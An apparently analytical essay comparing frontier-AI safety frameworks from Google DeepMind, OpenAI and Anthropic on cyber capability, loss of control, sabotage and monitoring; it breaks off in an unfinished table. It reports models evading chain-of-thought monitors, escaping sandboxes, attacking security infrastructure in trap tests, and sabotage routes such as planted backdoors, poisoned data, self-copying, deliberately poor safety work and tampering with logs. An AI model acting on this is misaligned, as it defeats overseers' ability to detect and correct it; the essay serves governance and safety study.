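| 2 | The model gives small organisations substantial help by removing the bottlenecks described in the High cyber level | The model broadly matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks. It can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring |
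| 3 | The model meets either condition in the Critical cyber level | The model outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects and works alone for long periods. It has enough situational awareness and stealth that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control" |

The definition of Tier 3 for loss of control therefore states explicitly that monitoring is inadequate. The wording closely resembles that of Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, which Google had removed from its own framework six weeks earlier. Google's level covered only situational awareness and stealth, while OpenAI's tier also requires superhuman performance and long periods of independent work. A model that could always escape its monitors but only matched a human expert would still be in Tier 2.

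The description of Tier 2 is perhaps more important for current models. A model at that tier can already evade chain-of-thought monitoring, so this widely used form of monitoring could fail well before Tier 3. OpenAI's examples for Tier 2 include finding and exploiting gaps in monitoring systems "if incentivized to do so". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, reported that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to, but did not state which loss-of-control tier the model had reached.

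Reaching a loss-of-control tier has few definite consequences. OpenAI describes all of these tiers except those for AI self-improvement as exploratory, and warns that they may change substantially. It lists no specific safeguard for any of the tiers. Under a general rule that covers all the risks in the document, OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. That rule mostly concerns publicly released models, but it extends to internal use "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

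OpenAI also keeps cyber offence and loss of control in separate columns. A model in Tier 3 for cyber offence can find unknown flaws and adapt to strong defences, skills it could use against a monitoring system. Yet a cyber finding does not automatically lead to a new assessment of loss of control. The Preparedness Framework goes further, since it at least requires safeguards against misalignment when a model reaches High.

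The Frontier Governance Framework could partly fill the gap. It requires OpenAI, when it accepts a risk, to record its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. For a model that depends on monitoring, an honest record would have to include the possibility that the monitor stops working. OpenAI could use the record to set a precise limit for each model, such as the rate of missed attacks at which it would withdraw the model from internal use. But this requirement does not commit the company to any particular limit or to publishing it.

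### The first Critical models

OpenAI had to apply its Critical level for the first time in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached the level. Before it was certain, OpenAI restricted the model's network and tool access, strengthened the protection of its weights, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

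For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, OpenAI requires monitoring during reinforcement learning and during evaluations that involve tools. The 7 August finding about Astra's cyber ability also led OpenAI to extend this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, including use by its own researchers. When the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

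OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. Because the model might have seen that material in training, OpenAI built another version of the test with 20 serious, more recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra was able to run its own code far more often than Sol was, while producing much less text. During the test, it also found two zero-day vulnerabilities and used them in an attack.

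Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that began when the browser opened a single web file, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. These results are strong evidence for the first condition in the Critical definition, which concerns zero-day exploits, although one browser and one operating system are a small sample of the "many" critical systems it mentions. The results are also directly relevant to monitoring, because OpenAI uses sandboxes and user permissions, among other barriers, to contain its models.

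OpenAI prepared for two ways Astra could cause severe cyber harm. The first was misuse. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In a set of cyber tests designed to get around the model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky, and at first offered the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers.

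The second was that the model might take unauthorised actions on its own. Here OpenAI relied first on alignment. It set traps in difficult cyber tests by giving models the chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. In another test, Astra did not try to bypass an automated reviewer that had rejected a command, although a poor configuration made this possible. The results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI's own tests, and a model that recognised the traps would have produced the same figures.

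Monitoring was the second layer. Classifiers check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop an activity automatically. Users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may then have to review the action before the task continues. If software connects to the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI wrote that these safeguards "cannot replace good alignment of our models as capabilities increase". This is its clearest general statement about the limits of monitoring, but OpenAI does not specify when the limit applies. It hopes future models will be so well aligned that the monitors never have to intervene.

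The second Critical model was GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA, a Singaporean news outlet, reported on 5 November 2026 that the previous model in that line, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been only at High. OpenAI's researchers used the new model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated highly severe. It also helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. OpenAI gave the model to selected customers in Daybreak Red, its programme for authorised work such as testing a client's defences, and planned to extend access to all approved members within weeks.

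Both ratings are hard to reconcile with the text of the framework. In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update. OpenAI had also committed to halting further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It can argue that it specified them in its August and September posts, since the framework does not say where the standard must appear, and that it paused the work that fell short. However, the posts mostly describe measures OpenAI has taken. A standard would also state how well those measures must work, so that outsiders could check whether Astra's safeguards met it instead of relying on OpenAI's judgment.

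### Four layers from training to release

OpenAI gave the fullest account of its current approach on 18 November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI now groups its protections into four layers: model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Each is supposed to help when another fails, by preventing the harm, limiting it or alerting someone who can intervene.

Suppose an agent has to repair a failing program and could do so quickly with another team's password. A well-aligned agent leaves the password alone, and a good sandbox keeps it out of reach. If the agent obtains the password anyway, a blocking safeguard may reject the command that uses it, and a monitor may detect the plan in the agent's reasoning, or the unusual login afterwards, and end the job.

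In 2025, under the appendix to the Preparedness Framework, one good argument could be enough for each danger. OpenAI now wants several protections at once. It monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments where they use tools.

How much OpenAI relies on each layer depends on the stage. During research, when it trains and tests a model, it knows least about the model's alignment and so relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring. It cuts training off from the live internet, gives the model few privileges, and runs it on virtual machines that separate it from the physical computer. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continuously try to break out of this environment or contact agents they should be isolated from. This helps keep the test up to date, because the attackers improve along with the models that OpenAI has to contain.

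The next stage is internal deployment, when employees use the model for practical work. OpenAI has to loosen the isolation at this stage, so it relies more on the other layers. According to IT之家, the company particularly wants to stop the model from bypassing security restrictions, leaking data or sending sensitive information to unauthorised places.

In external deployment, people and organisations outside OpenAI use the model, and it may work on their own computers. Alignment and system-level controls matter even more as access widens. OpenAI cannot isolate a customer's laptop as it does a training cluster, though for Astra it monitors all external use that involves tools. In its September overview, OpenAI called alignment the "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour and monitoring an additional layer.

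Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review of whether the combined protections are sufficient for its capabilities and the access it will have. OpenAI may also involve the Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee the decision. For Astra, the company also had to evaluate the model's alignment before employees could use it. Such reviews can prevent a poorly understood model from gaining access merely because it performs well.

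### Whether layers can replace a limit

The best argument for OpenAI's approach is that every safeguard fails sometimes. On 20 September 2026, a model in training exploited a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and gained limited internet access despite its isolation. A developer that relied on isolation alone would have had no safeguard left. The chance that several safeguards all fail can be very small. If three each miss one dangerous act in ten, and their failures are independent, only one act in a thousand gets past all three.

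Using several layers of safeguards also lets OpenAI consider what a model can access. A model that always evaded its monitor would pose limited danger on an isolated machine with no passwords and no network. A less stealthy model with control of OpenAI's production systems could do serious damage before anyone responded to an alarm. Under a single threshold for how well the monitor works, the first model would count as more dangerous. OpenAI can instead keep the first model isolated and demand stronger evidence about the second. It can also adjust the balance of safeguards as it learns more, whereas Google dropped its fixed level before it had affected any decisions.

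This argument depends heavily on the layers being independent, and strong cyber ability makes that less likely. A model that can escape a sandbox may be able to use the same skill to alter logs or disable a monitor. If two of the three layers always fail together, one dangerous act in a hundred gets through, ten times as many as before. Listing four safeguards therefore does not guarantee four separate protections, and the kind of model OpenAI rates as Critical is the most likely to defeat several at once.

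The evidence for one layer can also depend on another. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's system flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol. OpenAI presented this as a sign of better alignment, but reported in the same overview that Astra was harder to monitor. The lower rate could mean that Astra behaved better or that the monitor missed more. The traps in the cyber tests independently give some support to OpenAI's interpretation, because testers could observe directly whether Astra attacked the wrong target.

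The more serious objection is that OpenAI has no rule for deciding when a layer has failed. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, the Preparedness Framework only requires it to check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not have to restrict the model during the review, and it can conclude that the other layers compensate. The 30-minute rule from August is more definite, but it concerns a single suspicious activity, so it would not help with a monitor that gradually misses more and raises fewer alarms.

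The standard for monitoring could slip gradually, as it could under version 3.1 of Google's framework. A monitor might catch 95% of deliberate attacks by one model, 85% by the next and 70% by the one after that. If OpenAI justified each drop by pointing to better alignment or a stronger sandbox, it would end up with a monitor that misses 30% of attacks without anyone having decided that this was acceptable. OpenAI could rely on several safeguards and still set a minimum standard for each.

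OpenAI's leaders seem to have accepted part of this objection, since the first of the shared limits that Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November concerns monitoring. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they suggest comparing models using perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, and other evaluations. Eight days before the proposal, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling on developers to agree how much monitoring must improve before they cross each capability threshold.

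Such a limit would be closer to Google's abandoned level than anything in the current Preparedness Framework is, because weak monitoring could stop a developer from building a more capable model even when its other safeguards looked strong. Altman and Brockman want common standards partly because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals. That is a fair reason, but OpenAI could adopt a minimum standard for its own monitors without waiting for an agreement. The proposal allows the limits to change as safeguards improve. The proposal will constrain OpenAI only if the company writes it into the new framework and says how it will measure whether monitoring is reliable.

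## Anthropic: a safety argument about sabotage, and no cyber threshold

Anthropic relies less on capability levels than Google or OpenAI does. It thinks a developer of models with the most dangerous capabilities should make a strong written argument that those models will not cause a catastrophe. A central subject of that argument is sabotage, Anthropic's name for harmful action by an AI system inside an organisation that relies on it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyber attack or for the point at which monitoring fails. The current version appears to be 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, six weeks after version 3.3.

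### Four thresholds, none of them for cyber attack

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) centres on a table of the capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. For each capability, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. It treats the industry recommendations as a goal, but does not promise to meet them alone.

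| Threshold | What brings a system under it | What Anthropic plans to do itself |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | It significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | Maintain or improve its present protections, including classifiers and controls on access |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | It can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response |
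| Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | An organisation relies on it heavily and gives it extensive access, and it has a moderate capacity for autonomy and subterfuge | Describe its models' abilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall risk in Risk Reports |
| Automated research in key domains | It can replace large, top-tier research teams or dramatically speed up their work | Log and analyse its AI development comprehensively, assess alignment systematically, and research much stronger security |

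Anthropic's policy used to mention cyber attacks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) listed "Cyber Operations" as the only capability that needed significant investigation. The entry described a model that could "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for example by finding new chains of zero-day exploits or running large intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic promised to consult experts, test its models before or after deployment, and consider giving different users different levels of access, but it set no threshold for cyber capabilities and made no safeguard compulsory. The changelog records no change to this treatment between version 2.0 (October 2024) and version 2.2 (May 2025).

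Anthropic set no cyber threshold because it did not know where to put one or what to require. It thought that cyber abilities could pose serious risks and might call for stricter safeguards, but also that these safeguards might turn out to be unnecessary, for instance because defenders could use the same abilities. The company intended to settle the matter in a later version, but it removed the entry in version 3.0 (February 2026).

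In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not explain the removal. They suggest that the company may have come to think that cyber attacks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The current policy gives their guess some support, because it uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. A cyber attack could cost billions of dollars without being catastrophic in this sense. On the other hand, six weeks after the removal, Anthropic withheld a model from general release because of its cyber abilities.

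Anthropic does have cyber tiers in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published shortly before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 to meet the requirements of that law and other regulations. According to the announcement, the framework includes a tiered system for evaluating models on cyber offence, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and on sabotage and loss of control. The announcement does not define the tiers or list the safeguards that go with them. It describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as the company's voluntary account of best practice, which may go further than the law, although only the compliance framework has tiers for cyber attack.

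Anthropic still recognizes the danger of offensive cyber operations, which it named as one of four risk categories in a June 2026 proposal for legislation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), an industry report from February, states that every member company has published a framework identifying advanced cyber threats as a key risk, and that thresholds for these threats can be hard to set and evaluate. Anthropic, a member, removed cyber operations from its main policy that February.

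### The threshold for misaligned systems

Anthropic brings a system under its misalignment threshold when four conditions hold together:

- An organisation relies on the system heavily.
- The system has extensive access to sensitive assets.
- It has a moderate capacity to pursue goals on its own.
- It has a moderate capacity for subterfuge.

Together, these must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

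How much an organisation relies on a model, and what it lets the model access, depend on the organisation as well as the model. A model that writes research code at Anthropic could meet the threshold there, while the same model summarising meetings at an insurance company would not. Google's Stealth and Situational Awareness level describes only what the model can do.

Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside large AI companies, where a model could influence its successors' training and the evidence about their safety. Suppose a model maintains the tests used to decide whether the next model is safe to release. It could loosen one slightly so that a dangerous tendency goes unnoticed. This would cause no immediate harm, but the company might later release a dangerous model on the basis of false evidence.

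The threshold concerns what a system could do if something directed it towards sabotage, "either deliberately or inadvertently", so it can apply even if the developer has found no harmful inclination. Inclinations matter at the next stage, when the developer must argue that its systems will not carry out such sabotage.

That argument can be simple at first. While the risk is merely plausible, Anthropic allows a developer to rely heavily on what the model cannot do. For example, a model that loses track of long tasks could hardly maintain a deception through several weeks of code review. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the developer to need some combination of the following:

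- internal compartmentalisation, restrictions and code review, which limit the opportunities for sabotage
- capability tests showing that the model cannot carry out irreversible sabotage, which would generally mean sabotage that nobody notices
- monitoring of the model's behaviour and use inside the company, restrictions on them, or both
- evidence that the model has no propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage its users

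Monitoring is therefore never presented as sufficient by itself. It is also not strictly necessary, because a developer could restrict the model instead. In version 2.0 of Google's framework, monitoring was necessary above the first level.

The capability tests come closest to setting a limit on how far a developer can rely on monitoring. If sabotage is irreversible mainly when nobody notices it, testing whether a model can commit it also partly tests the people and systems watching. If the model plants a backdoor (a hidden way into a program) during such a test and neither the reviewers nor the monitor finds it, the developer can no longer argue that the model lacks the ability. It also knows that its monitor can miss the act, so it would have to rely more on restrictions or on evidence of good propensities. Anthropic does not specify how many missed backdoors would defeat the safety argument.

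Anthropic's commitment is narrower than the recommendation. Anthropic promises to describe its monitoring and the remaining risk in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It expects to make the full argument but does not guarantee this, because its models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. It must either keep each safeguard as described in a Risk Report or track and report noteworthy changes. It should also try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk. Anthropic could therefore reduce its monitoring, but it would have to disclose any significant reduction.

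### When the evidence itself may be false

Anthropic gives its most direct warning about oversight when discussing its threshold for automated research. A developer reaches this threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. It also reaches the threshold if AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly in large part because of automation, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. For example, if computing power and efficiency together used to grow ninefold each year, they would now have to grow about 81-fold.

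In version 3.4, Anthropic clarified that a steady pace of progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. This makes sense for a threshold about runaway acceleration, but it leaves a gap in oversight, because models could be doing much of the work behind a safety assessment while overall progress held steady.

At this threshold, Anthropic recommends the same kinds of safeguards against misalignment as before, but "to a greater degree". It warns that AI systems may by then do much of the research behind risk assessments and may be very good at deception and hiding evidence. Developers should therefore carefully examine whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. That evidence could include test results, research summaries and the logs a monitor depends on.

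In response, Anthropic plans to have "eyes on everything" in its internal AI development. It intends to collect logs of all critical development activity in one place and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious conduct by people or AI systems, and training that departs from the published principles for its models. It also recommends that companies in the industry apply controls even to their chief executives and most privileged engineers, who might otherwise get around the rules on using models internally.

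Comprehensive logs would make it harder for a model to act unobserved. But if an AI model analyses the logs, Anthropic needs evidence that this model is trustworthy and competent. A copy of the suspected model might overlook the same conduct that the original was inclined to commit. Anthropic's general warning about manipulated evidence covers a model that uses its cyber skills to alter the logs, but the threshold does not mention cyber ability.

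### From an affirmative case to regular reports

The sabotage argument grew out of an earlier rule about AI research. Under version 2.2, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic would reach a threshold called AI R&D-4. Anthropic would then have to write an affirmative case, a document identifying the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. The case would include evidence about the model's capabilities and alignment and describe safeguards such as monitoring. Anthropic said in the changelog that the main danger at this level was autonomous sabotage inside a company.

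*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), written before the obligation applied, covers the models that the company had deployed by the summer of 2025. It concludes that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that misaligned autonomous actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, so that it would not depend only on its judgement that a model was still below AI R&D-4.

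The next such model was Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. Before looking at any tests, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on it gives reasons to expect little danger, such as experience with earlier models and the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned model. Anthropic then reports that its alignment assessment found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. It argues that Opus 4.6 could not have undermined that assessment, partly because the model was not reliable enough on complex tasks. The argument needs this claim, since a test of good behaviour is worth little if the model can manipulate it. However, the claim also makes the conclusion depend on a weakness that later models are likely to lose.

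METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. The lack of incidents is useful evidence about obvious misconduct, but weaker evidence about sabotage, which succeeds by going unnoticed. A developer also cannot have such evidence when it decides whether to release a model.

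Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic replaced the policy that had prompted it. Version 3.0 made sabotage a separate threshold and introduced regular Risk Reports, so the subject came up sooner and more often. Anthropic put sabotage first among the threats from autonomous AI in its February 2026 Risk Report. But the new version weakened the duty to show that the risk was acceptable. Anthropic no longer had to produce an affirmative case, although it recommended that the whole industry make a "strong argument".

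Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of any public model that is significantly more capable than those it has already covered. It has a similar duty for internal models, within 30 days of determining that one poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Covering internal models improves on a rule that applies only at release, because most opportunities for sabotage arise while a company uses its own model internally.

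Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company used heavily but gave to few outsiders. Three days later, Anthropic corrected the document, which had given the impression that a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, had tested the whole monitoring system. The team had tested only one key component. The difference is substantial for a safety argument because a monitor can fail at a part that nobody has attacked.

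### How monitoring supports the August 2026 argument

Anthropic made its most detailed argument about sabotage in the Risk Report of August 2026. The report covers three threats: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Cyber attack is not a fourth, although hacking skills could help with some of the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considers under misalignment. These include:

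- deliberately poor work on safety research, or active interference with it
- backdoors in code or poisoned training data that would help a later misaligned model
- a model copying itself out of the company, or running hidden copies of itself within it
- interference in other AI companies or in governments

The report examines two models, Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal one called Model 2. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

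1. The models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which are abilities to intentionally undermine the mechanisms that Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them.
2. Severe misalignment that affected a model's behaviour everywhere would therefore probably have come to light. Anthropic has not observed any, so it considers this kind very unlikely.
3. A model might still misbehave in ways Anthropic already knows about, or only in particular circumstances. To cause a catastrophe by reversible means, it would probably have to act many times. Some of those acts would take place where a monitor was watching, the monitor would detect at least one, and the company would respond in time.
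4. Irreversible harm could come from a model that copied itself elsewhere or ran hidden copies of itself. Anthropic argues separately that it would probably stop these before they led to catastrophe.

This argument does not require a nearly perfect monitor. Suppose a monitor has an independent 30% chance of catching each harmful act. A model that needs ten acts to succeed would escape notice only about 3% of the time, while a model that needs one would escape notice 70% of the time. A weak monitor may therefore protect well against a long campaign of sabotage but poorly against a single decisive break-in.

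The calculation also depends heavily on the first claim. If a model can find out where the monitor does not operate, its chances of detection are no longer independent, and it can carry out all ten acts unseen. The absence of past alarms would then be weak evidence about the model's goals. Strong covert capabilities would therefore defeat both the evidence that a model behaves well and the main safeguard against misbehaviour. Their role in Anthropic's argument is much like that of Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 in Google's framework. Google defined a capability level, whereas Anthropic claims that its models lack these capabilities and must defend that claim again for each new group of models.

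Anthropic admits that deliberately poor work is inherently hard to detect. It also considers its safeguards only somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if a model had severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had discovered. In that case, it relies mainly on such misalignment being improbable. Anthropic is arguably judging that monitoring would not be enough against the worst kind of model, although it does not make this a rule.

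Anthropic disclosed that its offline, or asynchronous, monitoring did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses disclosed failures, including agents that had unmonitored access to sensitive resources. Such gaps weaken the third step, because repeated misconduct leads to detection only if some of it happens where a monitor operates.

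Anthropic responded at the end of August with *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It reported that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents and was building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. It had paused the riskier training environments for several weeks while it built a classifier for them, which it modified to avoid rewarding the model for evading the monitor. Most training had resumed, but some environments remained closed until staff could review them by hand or install a newer version of the classifier.

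In the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also raised its overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, to "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The change is a reasonable response to new evidence, and it supports METR's caution about a conclusion that had rested partly on weeks without incident. But under version 3.4, a move from very low to low risk doesn't trigger any additional safeguards.

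### Restricting Mythos Preview without a threshold

Anthropic can act on cyber risk without a threshold, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, the company gave the model only to selected organisations because it considered the advance in offensive cyber ability too large for general release. The organisations used it in Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software. Anthropic later announced that it was extending the project to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries.

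The policy's table did not require this restriction. Anthropic based its decision on a judgement about this particular model and the people who might misuse it. In the model's system card, the company reported the cyber results in a separate chapter from the results for chemical and biological weapons and for autonomy.

In June, Anthropic adopted a more permanent arrangement and introduced two versions of its next model. Mythos 5, which remained available by invitation, scored far above Claude Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development, but only modestly above Mythos Preview. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but more classifiers. When these detect cyber use, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 takes over. As a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, according to Anthropic's system card for the two models.

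This method depends on the classifiers recognising a dangerous request. A jailbreak, an unusual way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, could give an attacker much of the stronger model's ability. Anthropic therefore proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, from those that release minor unwanted behaviour to those that make a model much more dangerous. Developers and governments could use it to discuss weaknesses in common terms. Anthropic does not grade the severity of failures in its internal monitors.

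The episode is good evidence that a developer may restrict a model when no rule requires it. Outsiders might still want a rule, because they could not have predicted the restriction from the policy and cannot tell from it what would justify lifting the restriction or whether the next model will be restricted too. Most of the safeguards protect against customers and thieves, but employees who use Mythos 5 for research get its full abilities, and for that use Anthropic relies on its sabotage argument. The argument applies however well a model scores at cyber attack, so it can cover an unskilled saboteur with broad access, but a high score does not by itself require Anthropic to strengthen the argument.

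### Why Anthropic prefers arguments to fixed lists

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy used AI Safety Levels, sets of required safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic still uses the term for its current safeguards, but has concluded that listing the controls for future models is "overly rigid". It now prefers to state what a developer should be able to show, and which attackers or failures the developer's argument must address.

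Anthropic's experience with its biological threshold supports this. In its February account of version 3.0, the company described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. A fixed level for stealth could have the same problem. A model that evaded its monitor in some artificial tests might fail to do so in real use, or might do better there because it had more time to explore.

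Tests can also lose their value as models improve. The August Risk Report, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), expresses lower confidence about Model 2 because the most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A threshold tied to those evaluations would have stopped distinguishing between models that differed in ability. A developer making a safety argument can instead bring in other evidence and explain how much it trusts each piece.

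A company can also satisfy a list of controls without showing that they work. For example, it could meet a requirement to monitor every internal agent with a monitor that hardly ever raises an alarm. To make a convincing safety argument, it would have to show that the monitor detects sabotage and that someone can respond in time. Williams and Freund also describe Anthropic's concern that the prospect of having to add expensive safeguards, or even pause, gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

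The critics object that an argument leaves the decision to the people who wrote it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the Risk Report after it is approved. Their explicit consent is required only when the decision depends heavily on comparison with the risks from other developers' models. Outside review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for it, or if a model has passed the automated research threshold and the published report omits important information.

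Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework" until independent reviewers are established. They also think the company is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks now that it has dropped its earlier promise to pause. Zvi objects that the reports may describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, a delay he thinks would have been acceptable a year earlier but is now quite long. A monitor that was adequate for the models of mid-July might already have to oversee a stronger model by mid-August.

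Anthropic accepts part of the criticism, acknowledging in its policy that developers may disagree greatly about what counts as a good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution would be for third parties to judge the arguments of all frontier developers. Meanwhile, it offers greater openness by giving at least 200 employees each Risk Report without redactions and requiring that outside reviewers have no financial interest in the company. It was already running trial reviews in February, before any of its models required one.

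This can be worthwhile, as when METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report and identified particular claims that needed better support. Williams and Freund also came to view the new policy more favourably as they studied it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer honesty about this to a promise the company would not keep.

Anthropic's openness addresses the criticism that it is secretive better than the criticism that it has too much discretion, because the company can still proceed when a reviewer calls a claim weak. Anthropic could limit this discretion, without returning to fixed lists, by stating in each Risk Report what evidence would overturn its claim about covert capabilities and what it would do in that case. METR or another reviewer could then check whether the company had done what it said.

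## Does a high cyber rating call for safeguards against the model itself?

The three frameworks differ first over what a high cyber rating is for. On the misuse view, the rating means that criminals could use the model, so the developer should protect against users. On the containment view, a model that can break into well-defended systems can also break out of the developer's own, so the rating should also trigger safeguards against the model itself.

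Google's framework follows the misuse view, and OpenAI's largely follows the containment view. Anthropic has no cyber rating in its main policy and asks instead what a model could do inside an organisation that relies on it.

### The case for treating cyber ability as misuse

A cyber rating measures what a model can do when asked. Testers tell it to attack, give it tools and often switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse. The rating is therefore weak evidence of whether the model would attack anyone without being told to.

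Google says it sets different safeguards for misuse and for AI research because different deployments could lead to severe harm in each case. A criminal usually gets access to a model when the company releases it. Employees could misuse it too, but Google considers its ordinary controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, enough to deal with that risk.

Cyber ability may also be a poor guide to which models need watching. One model might find flaws in any program an engineer gives it but be unable to tell which of its own actions the company records. Another might be mediocre at hacking but very good at persuading a reviewer to approve a harmful change. A developer that chose safeguards by cyber score would guard heavily against the first and overlook the second. Google's level for stealth and situational awareness targets the abilities a model would need to evade oversight.

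Monitoring a model takes extra computing power, and isolating it makes it less useful to the people working with it. If a company had to apply both safeguards to every model that was good at finding bugs, the defensive work for which such models are most valuable would slow down.

### The case for treating it as a containment problem

Developers confine models with the same general kind of software that cyber tests target, so a high score is direct evidence that the confinement might fail, whatever the model is inclined to do. OpenAI accepts this in its Preparedness Framework, saying that a Critical model might hack military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also writes that its approach to such models must withstand both misalignment and malicious people, "either internal or external".

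A model can break out of its restrictions without having hostile goals. Developers train agents to keep trying when a first attempt fails, and an agent that cannot finish its task by permitted means may treat a firewall as another obstacle to remove. A more skilled agent can remove more of these obstacles.

Ability is also easier to measure than inclination. A model might behave well only because it has noticed it is being tested, but it cannot fake a working exploit. It could hide its skill by performing badly on purpose, so a high score is more informative than a low one. On the containment view, a developer should apply safeguards when a model scores high, then use evidence about the model's inclinations to decide how strict to make them.

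The two views differ less if models that are good at hacking are usually stealthy as well. A model that can take over a well-defended server can probably take over a logging server too. Such a model would reach Google's cyber and stealth levels at about the same time, so it would matter less which level triggered the safeguards. Google's findings on Gemini 4 Argon fit this pattern, since the company could not rule out that the model was approaching both levels. But one model is weak evidence, and version 3.1 does not require Google to count a cyber result as evidence of stealth.

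### One model under three frameworks

Suppose a company trains a model that can find unknown flaws in hardened systems and exploit them without human help. The company does not release the model, but several hundred of its engineers use it to write and test code, and none of them means any harm.

| | Google DeepMind (version 3.1) | OpenAI (version 2) | Anthropic (version 3.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
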